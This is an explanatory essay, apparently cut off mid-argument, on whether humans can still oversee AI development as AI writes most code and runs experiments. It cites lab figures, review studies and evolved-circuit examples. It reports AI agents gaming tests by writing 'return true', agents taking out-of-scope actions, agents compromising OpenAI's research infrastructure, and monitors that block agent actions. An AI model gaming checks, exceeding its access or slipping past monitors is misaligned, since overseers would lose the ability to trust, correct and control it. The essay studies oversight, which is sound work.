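# Human oversight of AI designs that exceed their designers' understanding

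## What it means to oversee an AI design

Human oversight of an AI design is people's ability to know what an AI developer is building, judge it, and change or stop it. "AI design" covers everything that determines a new AI system: the architecture of the neural network, the code, data and reward signals used to train it, the experiments that guided the developers' choices, and the trained network itself. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work, so each piece of code had a human author who knew it. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and run a growing share of the experiments. Researchers call this use of AI to do the research and engineering behind new AI "AI R&D automation".

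Taken far enough, automation leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, predicted such an "intelligence explosion" in 1964, as Toner, Beers and colleagues recount in *When AI Builds AI* (2026). Their report comes from a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held with people from AI companies, government and universities. The participants disagreed about whether AI progress would speed up or plateau. They worried about oversight even without an explosion, because as AI does more of the work, fewer of the results are in a form that people can follow, and competition between companies leaves less time to review them.

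### The layers of a design

A neural network's architecture is its fixed structure, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic it has, how wide they are, and which results feed into which. A competent engineer can usually read the description in an afternoon and learn what kinds of computation the network could carry out and roughly what it will cost to run. The description doesn't show what the network will do, because the same architecture can translate, play chess or write poetry depending on how developers train it.

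Training code is ordinary software. It feeds data to the network, spreads the work over thousands of chips, and adjusts the network's numbers. People can read it line by line, as they would read a payroll program, and a careful reader can find a bug, a wrong setting or a backdoor that somebody planted. The core of the procedure is short enough to write down in its simplest form:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The weights, w, are the numbers that determine what the network does. L(w) measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, for instance how poorly it predicts the next word of a text. ∇L(w) gives, for every weight, how fast L(w) would increase if that weight went up a little, and η is a small step size. So each step nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats that step an enormous number of times with fresh examples. Someone who has read the training code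 knows exactly how this procedure works but very little about the network it will produce.

A language model first trains on so much text that nobody reads it all, though people can look at samples and at the rules for filtering it. Post-training then refines the model for particular tasks, and it accounts for a growing part of the gains in ability, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in an "environment", a practice setting with some way of scoring the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A person can read an environment and its scoring rule, and may well spot a loophole. But the scorer is often another AI. Toner and colleagues describe developers using language models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data, grade solutions and do safety training. A reviewer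 who looks up what a model was rewarded for may find only an instruction to a second model, whose verdicts are also hard to predict.

People can read and approve a reward without knowing how the model will apply what it learned to situations that training never covered. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives an example from an incident involving the company's agents and Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people to get what they needed, but they took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere in training.

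Developers decide what goes into an AI design by running experiments. A team has an idea, such as a new way of filtering data, writes code to test it, runs the test and analyses the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI research into similar steps. A reader can learn from the code, logs, graphs and written conclusions why the developers kept one feature and dropped another, and whether the evidence was good. The biggest experiments are harder to follow. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's large training runs are themselves experiments, that their results sometimes surprise the company, and that the results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

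### Grown more than designed

Anyone with access to a model's weights can open the file and find what Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), calls "vast matrices of billions of numbers". Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a video game character speaks a line because a human programmed it in. When a language model summarises a financial document, no one can point to where somebody decided that it should choose certain words over others.

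Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Amodei credits an earlier version of the phrase to Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and compares developing AI to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the exact shape the plant takes. AI developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms inside the network emerge from those choices. A bridge inspector can compare a bridge with its drawings, but an engineer could understand every line of the training code and still have no blueprint to compare the network with.

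Interpretability is the field that studies how a finished AI model works. Pachocki likens it to neuroscience, in that researchers find small mechanisms but cannot describe how the whole works in terms they fully understand. According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts people can recognise, in a medium-sized model. He thought that even a small model might hold a billion or more. If that guess is right, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the features in the model they studied.

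On its own, the fact that an AI design exceeds its designers' understanding implies less about oversight than it might seem to. Amodei lists economies and snowflakes among the things that people understand, and sometimes control, at the level of principles without knowing the details. Farmers manage crops without blueprints, and developers can likewise control the conditions of training and test how the resulting model behaves. But tests work worst on deceit, the failure that matters most. Amodei compares checking a model for deceit by talking to it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since the answer may tell you something but you wouldn't want to rely on it.

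The weights were just as opaque when people wrote all the training code by hand. Automation instead affects the other layers of the design, which people could read and mostly did.

### Too much to read, or too hard to follow

A design can exceed its designers' understanding through volume alone. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new training environments, far more than one person could have built. Each environment may be easy to understand, but at an hour each, a reviewer would need about half a working year to read them all.

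A design can also exceed its designers' understanding through depth. Chan and colleagues mention that automated research might rest on novel mathematics. Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-line replacement for the one-line training rule above. The new rule does better in every test, but the argument for why it works takes forty pages and uses a branch of mathematics that no one at the company has studied. The designers could read the rule in a minute but might need years to understand it, if they ever did.

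When there is too much material to review, it helps to add reviewers, divide up the work, check a sample, or use software that points people to the parts that matter. These measures help little when the material is too hard to understand, since additional reviewers with the same training won't be able to follow the argument either. That problem calls for better explanations, a way to check a result without understanding it, or a simpler design that performs slightly worse.

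The boundary between volume and depth is less clean than that suggests, because enough volume, combined with staff turnover, can turn into depth. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), the MIT computer scientist Weizenbaum criticized giant military programs, such as the ones that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of those programmers had moved on by the time the systems came into use. Every line had a human author and was presumably readable, but no person or small team understood the whole. As a result, Weizenbaum argued, decisions came to rest on rules that nobody knew explicitly, and nobody dared change the rules because a substantial modification would probably break the system. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, as quoted on the website Edge, he added that a computer can become so enmeshed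 in a structure that people cannot remove it without fatally damaging the whole.

Depth also depends on who is trying to understand the design. In his thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) pointed out that a system can be incomprehensible to some people and not to others. An airline reservation system can be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg also warned against mistaking an understanding of the code for an understanding of the system, which includes the people around it and the problem it is meant to solve. For an AI design, then, "too deep" has to mean too deep for the experts a company can get in the time it has.

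In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, worried mainly that people would understand machines too late. He allowed that they might in principle come to understand any machine, but this could happen long after it had finished the job, when criticism would no longer matter. One of his examples was a checkers program that learned from its own games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. It learned by adjusting numerical weights, much as a neural network does. But people had chosen what each weight stood for, such as the value of a piece or its freedom to move, so the programmer could inspect the weights and see which features the program had learned to favor. A developer who looks at the weights of a modern neural network has no such list of what they stand for.

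### Knowing, judging and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They are writing about finished systems, such as a hospital tool that reads brain scans, and partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI. Chan and colleagues apply the idea to development, where they say people have oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. Together, the two definitions cover knowing what is going on, judging whether it is acceptable, and being able to do something about it.

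Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. An engineer may see a change to the training code but not know whether it is good. A safety team may conclude that a training run should stop but lack the authority to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. Wiener described the reverse case, where people have the means to act but lack the information. He compared it to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. Wiener warned that even with an off switch, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

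OpenAI's account of its own practice is mostly about intervening. According to a company post quoted by Fortune (2026), people there still choose what to research and which findings to follow up, and they have the final word on whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Those are the decisions one would most want people to keep. Their worth as oversight still depends on what people know, and a manager who chooses between results that AI systems produced, analysed and wrote up knows mainly what those systems reported.

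### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues turn all this into a simple model with four quantities. Oversight demand is how much oversight the development process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise as well as staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is what people actually do. The oversight gap is what remains:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

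Capacity gets its own term because a company may review less than it could. Suppose AI agents at a company produce 300 code changes a week that need human review. The engineers could properly review 200, but under deadline pressure they review 120. The gap is 180 changes, and 80 of those go unreviewed because the company chose to spend the engineers' time on something else, not because it has too few reviewers. Hiring more engineers would raise capacity but might not reduce the gap.

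Nobody can put numbers on most of this. People disagree about how much speed and money oversight is worth, and therefore about the right amount of it, so Chan and colleagues only try to identify what would raise or lower demand for it.

Automation could narrow the gap in several ways. If AI takes over routine coding, researchers have more time for checking, though Chan and colleagues concede in a footnote that researchers may also spend that time making the models more capable. AI systems leave far more extensive records than human colleagues do, including logs and written reasoning. A company can also monitor an AI agent around the clock, which human employees would not accept. AI tools might do some of the overseeing better or more cheaply than people. And if AI systems come to make fewer mistakes than human engineers, overseers will have fewer to catch.

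There are more ways oversight could get worse. Results may become harder to understand and errors harder to notice. Companies may employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the familiarity with a codebase that comes from working in it. A faster pace makes people careless. If few researchers are left, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people whom hardly anyone can check. All of these changes reduce either the capacity for oversight or the oversight people achieve. Demand for oversight goes up if AI systems make more errors than people, if they learn to exploit flaws in the scoring of their work, or if someone tampers with their training data. It also goes up because they produce more code and experiments per day, and because each decision matters more when the next model could be a much bigger jump than the last.

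Several of these affect the same quantity in opposite directions, so we can't tell from the model whether automation is good or bad for oversight. The optimistic reading relies on a comparison with programming languages, made by Chan and colleagues and by some observers in Toner and colleagues' report. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, with roughly one instruction for each machine operation. Later programmers write in high-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their work into machine code. Hardly anyone reads the machine code any more, yet software has become far more complex and still does roughly what its programmers intended. Handing the coding to AI may be the next step in the same progression.

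The comparison is fair, but it depends heavily on what makes compilers reliable. A compiler follows fixed rules to preserve the definite meaning of the source code, and vast numbers of programmers have tested it by using it. Chan and colleagues note that compiler bugs are rare, though they can still cause subtle problems. An AI agent gets an instruction in English that leaves most of the details open, and it fills them in. It also needs more supervision than a compiler, which runs without anyone stepping in. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in September 2026 that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents between four and eight hours.

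That figure may well fall as the agents improve. A fall could mean either that the agents need less oversight or that they are getting less of it. To tell the two apart, Chan and colleagues propose that companies re-examine AI-produced code and analyses, count the defects, and sort them by how closely people had checked the work at the time. Chan and colleagues found little data on how often errors introduced by AI get past human review.

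## How much of AI development people still check

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that no leading AI company has published figures on how well its staff understand the work of its AI agents. They want independent examiners to test that understanding directly. For now, outsiders have to infer it from what companies publish about how much of the work AI does, and from open-source projects, where anyone can look up who reviewed which change.

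### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the fullest figures on code. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80 per cent figure is probably an underestimate, because the company counts only production code that it can trace to Claude, and the tracing has gaps. The rest isn't all human work, since other software generated some of it automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when scripts and experimental code are included. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI and Google also say that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

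In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and Anthropic thinks even that was somewhat high. A 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog argues that the amount of code can overstate productivity because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. Its author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

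The raw volume of code matters more for oversight than for productivity, because somebody has to read even low-value code to find out whether it is harmless.

Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a code change takes eight hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it in one hour, the job shrinks from ten hours to three, and review goes from a fifth of the total to two thirds. Even if AI wrote the change instantly, the job would still take two hours, and only cutting the review could make it faster. Anthropic has added an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge.

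The rate at which staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over while it is working also fell steadily for a year. By May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second Claude model judged each session, counting it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Careless checking could therefore push the success rate up, because engineers don't correct mistakes they overlook.

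### The time it takes to read

A rough calculation shows what an eightfold increase does to reviewers:

hours of review = lines of code ÷ lines read per hour

A careful reviewer might get through 200 to 400 lines of code an hour, though dense numerical code would take longer and repetitive code much less time. If an engineer used to produce 200 lines a day, a colleague needed between half an hour and an hour to review them. At eight times the volume, or 1,600 lines a day, the colleague needs four to eight hours.

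In a team where everyone reviews about as much as they produce, each person would then spend between half and all of the working day reading, depending on how fast they read. In one hour a day, they would get through 200 to 400 of the 1,600 lines, or between an eighth and a quarter.

The reading could take longer than that, because the calculation assumes one reader per change. When a person wrote the code, the reviewer was the second person to understand it. When Claude writes it, the engineer who asked for the change has to read it too, or the reviewer will be the only person who has. Two careful readers would need eight to sixteen hours between them, but engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it. Full review is still possible on these numbers, though engineers would spend most of their time on it, and few chose the profession for that kind of work.

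### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measures Claude's role in AI R&D as a whole, not just in code. As of August 2026, Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

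Anthropic took these labels from a scale by the research group Epoch AI. An AI system "leads" if it completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, redirects it and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do this without understanding what they approve. The 26 per cent therefore includes both work that people examined closely and work they approved with little scrutiny.

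A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. Separate Claude models then assigned the level of automation. Anthropic therefore relied on Claude to grade Claude, and the line between collaborating and leading is unclear enough that a different grader might have reached quite a different percentage. A quirk in the grading is unlikely to explain the jump since February, though, if Anthropic applied the same standard in both months. Outsiders can't easily check the results. When the evaluation organisation METR examined the company's internal data for *Independent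 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic also published a rare count of what people review. According to IT之家, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent sessions each week, and the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer. Another monitor checks actions before agents carry them out. In August it blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion agent decisions, or roughly 20,000. That monitor screens for dangerous actions, so it isn't meant to stop an agent from running a harmless but badly designed experiment and drawing the wrong conclusion.

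### Agent labour at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than total human working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio into 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, spread across agents running simultaneously, including agents launched by other agents.

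The ratio is more useful as a guide to supervision than as a measure of work done, because an agent may do a person's morning of work in minutes or spend an hour on an approach that fails. To watch all the agents' work live, the average researcher would have to follow three agents at once, all day, and do nothing else. The heaviest users would presumably have far more to follow, since the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's prices for outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

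Researchers intervened in over half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, which shows that they do pay some attention. OpenAI sorted tasks by how long a person would have needed, not how long the agent ran. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. A single short correction counts as an intervention. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest thing to a published measure of human understanding, though not a very close one. A researcher may intervene after reading the code and finding a flaw, or may see an error message and tell the agent to try again.

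### Review in open-source projects

Open-source projects provide more direct evidence about checking. GitHub, a website where developers share code, records every pull request (a proposed change to a codebase) and who commented on it or approved it. Bodkin and colleagues used these records to study 224 organisations and 2,135 of their repositories (the folders that hold a project's code). Of these organisations, 179 were AI developers and 45 were broader groups, such as Google and Microsoft, for which the study covered only AI projects. They compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents came into use. Developers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests in each quarter.

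Bodkin and colleagues counted a change as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review within eight weeks. They detected AI use from traces that coding tools leave, such as a line crediting Claude Code, the account name of a known agent, or an identifying label on the branch. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of pull requests had such traces. The real share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and a common way of merging changes erases the traces. Pull requests with "no detected AI use" may therefore still contain AI-written code.

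Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call "fleet operators", because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They assume that these accounts use automation tools but didn't check whether the tools involved AI.

| Type of change | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
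|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.35–2.23 | 0.80 |

For ordinary changes, the review rate hardly moved. It was lower for changes with detected AI use, typically by about eight percentage points, but that gap disappears when projects with more regular contributors count for more. So this isn't good evidence that people skip review because AI wrote the code.

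The review rate for high-volume accounts is much lower. It has been below 30 per cent since February 2026, and these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5 to 15 per cent in two years. Part of the fall in their review rate reflects a change in which projects were active. Among the 332 repositories active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44 per cent of these accounts' changes in June 2026, compared with 44 to 55 per cent in early 2024. The newer projects seem to be the ones where automated changes are merged with almost no human review.

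Review comments fell almost everywhere. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines were at 36 per cent of their early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use and 46 per cent for changes without it. Most of this decline comes from changes getting longer. Calculated from totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and about 770 with it, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups.

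That may still mean less attention to each line. But the comment rate is only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can study a good change closely and have nothing to say. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and better code ought to attract fewer comments. The study's line counts also include automatically generated files, which nobody would normally discuss. And a comment doesn't prove understanding, because a reviewer can object to a variable name without knowing what the code does. The proxy still has some value, since earlier research that Bodkin and colleagues cite linked participation in code review to fewer defects after release.

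Comments fell nearly as much on changes without detected AI use, which is harder to explain. Many of those changes may have involved AI that left no trace, or reviewers with longer queues may have become hastier about everything, including code their colleagues wrote by hand. The study can't separate the two explanations.

These reviewers are also under less pressure than Anthropic's. The median regular contributor's output rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter in early 2024 to about 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. The later figure is roughly 280 lines per working day, which would take 40 to 85 minutes to read at the rate assumed above. If comment rates halved under that load, it would be surprising for reviewers inside AI companies to stay as thorough under an eightfold increase. But those companies, unlike most open-source projects, can pay people to review code and require them to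 do it.

### Teams that stopped reading code

Some teams have dropped human review on purpose. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, which makes access management and security software. In February 2026 three of its engineers published a manifesto for a "software factory" in which humans must neither write nor review code. The engineers write specifications, devise test scenarios and watch the scores. StrongDM's technology chief, Justin McCarthy, suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI had room for improvement.

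The case for working this way is that coding models had become reliable by late 2025, and that software that is cheap to build makes far more testing possible. StrongDM's agents built working replicas of services such as Slack, Jira and Okta, which the team uses to run thousands of test scenarios an hour without touching the real services. Few companies would have paid people to build such replicas. A person reading the code can only imagine how it will behave in those scenarios.

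Early on, StrongDM's agents wrote "return true", an instruction that makes a piece of code report success whatever happens, so the code passed its tests but did nothing useful. The team responded by writing detailed accounts of how a real customer would use the software and hiding them from the agents that wrote it. It then used an AI model to estimate how often a customer would get what they needed. The Stanford article objects that an AI checking the software may have the same blind spots as the AI that built it. It also warns that when such software fails, nobody may know why, because the people who could have worked it out stopped reading code years earlier.

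Engineers at StrongDM can tell whether a replica of Slack is right because they know what Slack is supposed to do. AI developers often lack this advantage, because a company that changes how it trains a model has no finished copy of the better model to compare the result with.

Anthropic may be moving in a similar direction. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a guide to the "steps of AI adoption" in which he wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and pushing towards step 4. According to Bodkin and colleagues' summary of the guide, a company on step 3 relies on automatic review and on controls over what goes into its agents, and people get involved only in exceptional cases. On step 4, Claude launches most of the agents, hundreds or thousands run at once, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Neither step requires anyone to show that they understand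 the result, even though the agents produce more code than people can review. Cherny's account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of engineers who direct and review Claude's work, unless practice varies between teams or changed quickly over the summer.

### What laboratory staff say

The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote in a 2026 statement on AI risk that human researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote of having no choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another had produced. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers.

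Anthropic published comments from staff who were speaking for themselves, not the company. One hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only a few people, and Selsam was arguing a case about risk, but employees have little to gain from saying publicly that they have lost track of their own work.

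Anthropic also describes a kind of oversight that wouldn't appear in review statistics. Colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run, which left them a little more aware of what the other was doing, but now they ask Claude. OpenAI reports the same shift as an efficiency gain. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. Those sessions existed to fix problems, but they also let an experienced engineer hear about odd experiments early.

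### What people still decide

OpenAI's staff keep the decisions on research priorities, scaling and release. Anthropic says that people are still better than Claude at choosing problems, judging which results to trust and recognising a dead end. OpenAI classified its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the company measured the amount of text, and a decision takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it.

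In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People at AI companies still have to make judgements such as whether a result from a small experiment will hold up at scale.

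Models are getting better at some of this too. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude might be a decent adviser for a researcher who is about to go off on a detour, but these results don't support letting it take over.

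People have also shown that they can still halt AI development work. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it imposed further security restrictions on Astra, and the following week the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59 per cent. Researchers offset about 85 per cent of that drop by moving computing power to other models.

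## Whether a design can be approved without being understood

People have long relied on things they couldn't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They had enough evidence of its effects on patients to justify using it. An AI company whose engineers no longer read most of a design might likewise approve it based on tests, a mathematical argument or the record of similar systems. How well this works depends on what the company needs to know about the design, and two cases from electronics show how much it can vary.

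### A circuit that evolved

Thompson (1996) used a program that imitates natural selection to design a circuit on a real chip, as described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. The circuit had to output a steady 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's cells and had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but the circuit had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer.

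A string of 1,800 bits described how to connect the cells. The program began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of the two tones, and scored the string by the difference between the output voltages for the two tones. It then copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others by recombining and randomly altering the high scorers. Only the score affected which circuits survived. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

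Thompson then froze cells one by one to see which mattered. Only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, but the circuit worked worse without them, perhaps because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. In later experiments, the circuit appeared to do nothing while a pulse was arriving, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end it responded correctly to its length. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate components reproduced this effect. The best guess was that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse.

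The tests had shown that the circuit could tell two tones apart on one corner of one chip, over the 10°C range that occurred during the experiment. When Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker for one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and voltages, but he acknowledged that nobody could test every combination.

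Tests with half-second tones also couldn't show whether the circuit would still work after a month, since some circuits run normally for a long time and then abruptly start behaving differently. The later analysis found that the whole circuit returned to the same stable state every time the input went high, which made a long-delayed failure very unlikely. Engineers could therefore answer an important question about the circuit's reliability without knowing how it kept time.

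### Chips that look like QR codes

Designers of the chips that send and receive radio signals in phones and cars have traditionally relied on experience and rules of thumb. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras automated part of the job. They represented each design as a grid of up to 25 by 25 pixels, with each pixel showing whether that spot on the chip's surface was raised or lowered. They trained neural networks to predict from the grid how the structure would scatter and radiate signals. A program then generated 4,000 random grids, picked the ones whose predicted properties came closest to the target, altered them and repeated the process.

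A 25-by-25 grid allows 2⁶²⁵ patterns, or about 10¹⁸⁸, and human designers had explored only the tidy-looking ones. The program designed a chip 0.3 millimetres across in about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The researchers manufactured several of the designs, which performed much as the networks had predicted, although their shapes went against the usual rules of thumb.

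*AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* (Toohey, 2026) summarises an account by Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer behind the work. One amplifier's layout reminded him of a QR code, and the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Sengupta is also directing a $10 million government and industry project to develop such chips with AI, according to Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025).

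Testing is more convincing here than it was for Thompson's circuit. Antennas and filters are linear, so their response to a mixture of signals is the sum of their responses to each signal alone. An engineer who measures a filter at closely spaced frequencies across its working range therefore knows how it will respond to any signal in that range, including ones that nobody tried. Amplifiers are harder to test because they distort strong signals, and engineers can learn little about ageing from measuring a few new chips. But the physics is well understood, the target is a set of numbers, and the only thing nobody can explain is why an odd-looking pattern performs better than a regular one.

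AI systems now help to design the hardware they run on. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's own AI chip. Engineers can often check an optimised digital circuit by requiring its outputs to match the original's. They can't check a new language model this way, because there is no original that it is supposed to match. The model also isn't linear, so engineers can't infer from its answers to two questions how it will answer a combination of them.

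### What a person has to know

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to what they want to know. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all of that, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, in which a computer carries out far more steps than anyone could follow.

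By this definition, opacity depends on the question someone asks. Thompson's circuit is fairly transparent to an engineer who asks whether it will seize up after a month, because the engineer only needs to know that it resets on every cycle. It is opaque to an engineer who asks whether it will work on another chip, because the answer depends on the physical effect that nobody managed to identify. Similarly, an AI model may be transparent enough for a company to predict how much it will cost to run, but opaque when the company asks whether it would sabotage its successor.

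Durán and Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that scientists can justifiably trust an opaque simulation's result if they have good reason to think the process behind it is reliable. Such reasons include systematic testing, checks that the results survive small changes in the assumptions, a record of earlier successes, and expert judgement. Weather forecasters work this way, with the advantage of finding out every day whether yesterday's forecast was right.

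AI developers get feedback like that on some questions, such as how well a model writes code, but little on whether a much more capable model would abuse powers that no earlier model has had. The successes of earlier models are weaker evidence on this question because those models lacked such powers.

### Approving an agent smarter than oneself

Someone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as it does by making those moves. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) study the more general problem this creates for an agent that builds a smarter one. The builder can't approve the new agent by checking each of its future actions, so it has to rely on more abstract reasons. Fallenstein and Soares named the problem after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who had noticed how hard it is to write a character smarter than the author.

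Abstract reasons can be good reasons to approve a design. The engineers who built IBM's Deep Blue couldn't predict which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But they knew that it searched possible continuations for positions that scored well on a measure of who was winning, so they had reason to expect that it would play well and do nothing but play chess.

Fallenstein and Soares examine a simplified case in which agents act only on proofs. A parent agent reasons with some set of mathematical rules, T, and wants to build a child that uses the same rules. The child will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. To approve the child without foreseeing what it will do, the parent needs to prove a general principle:

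if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

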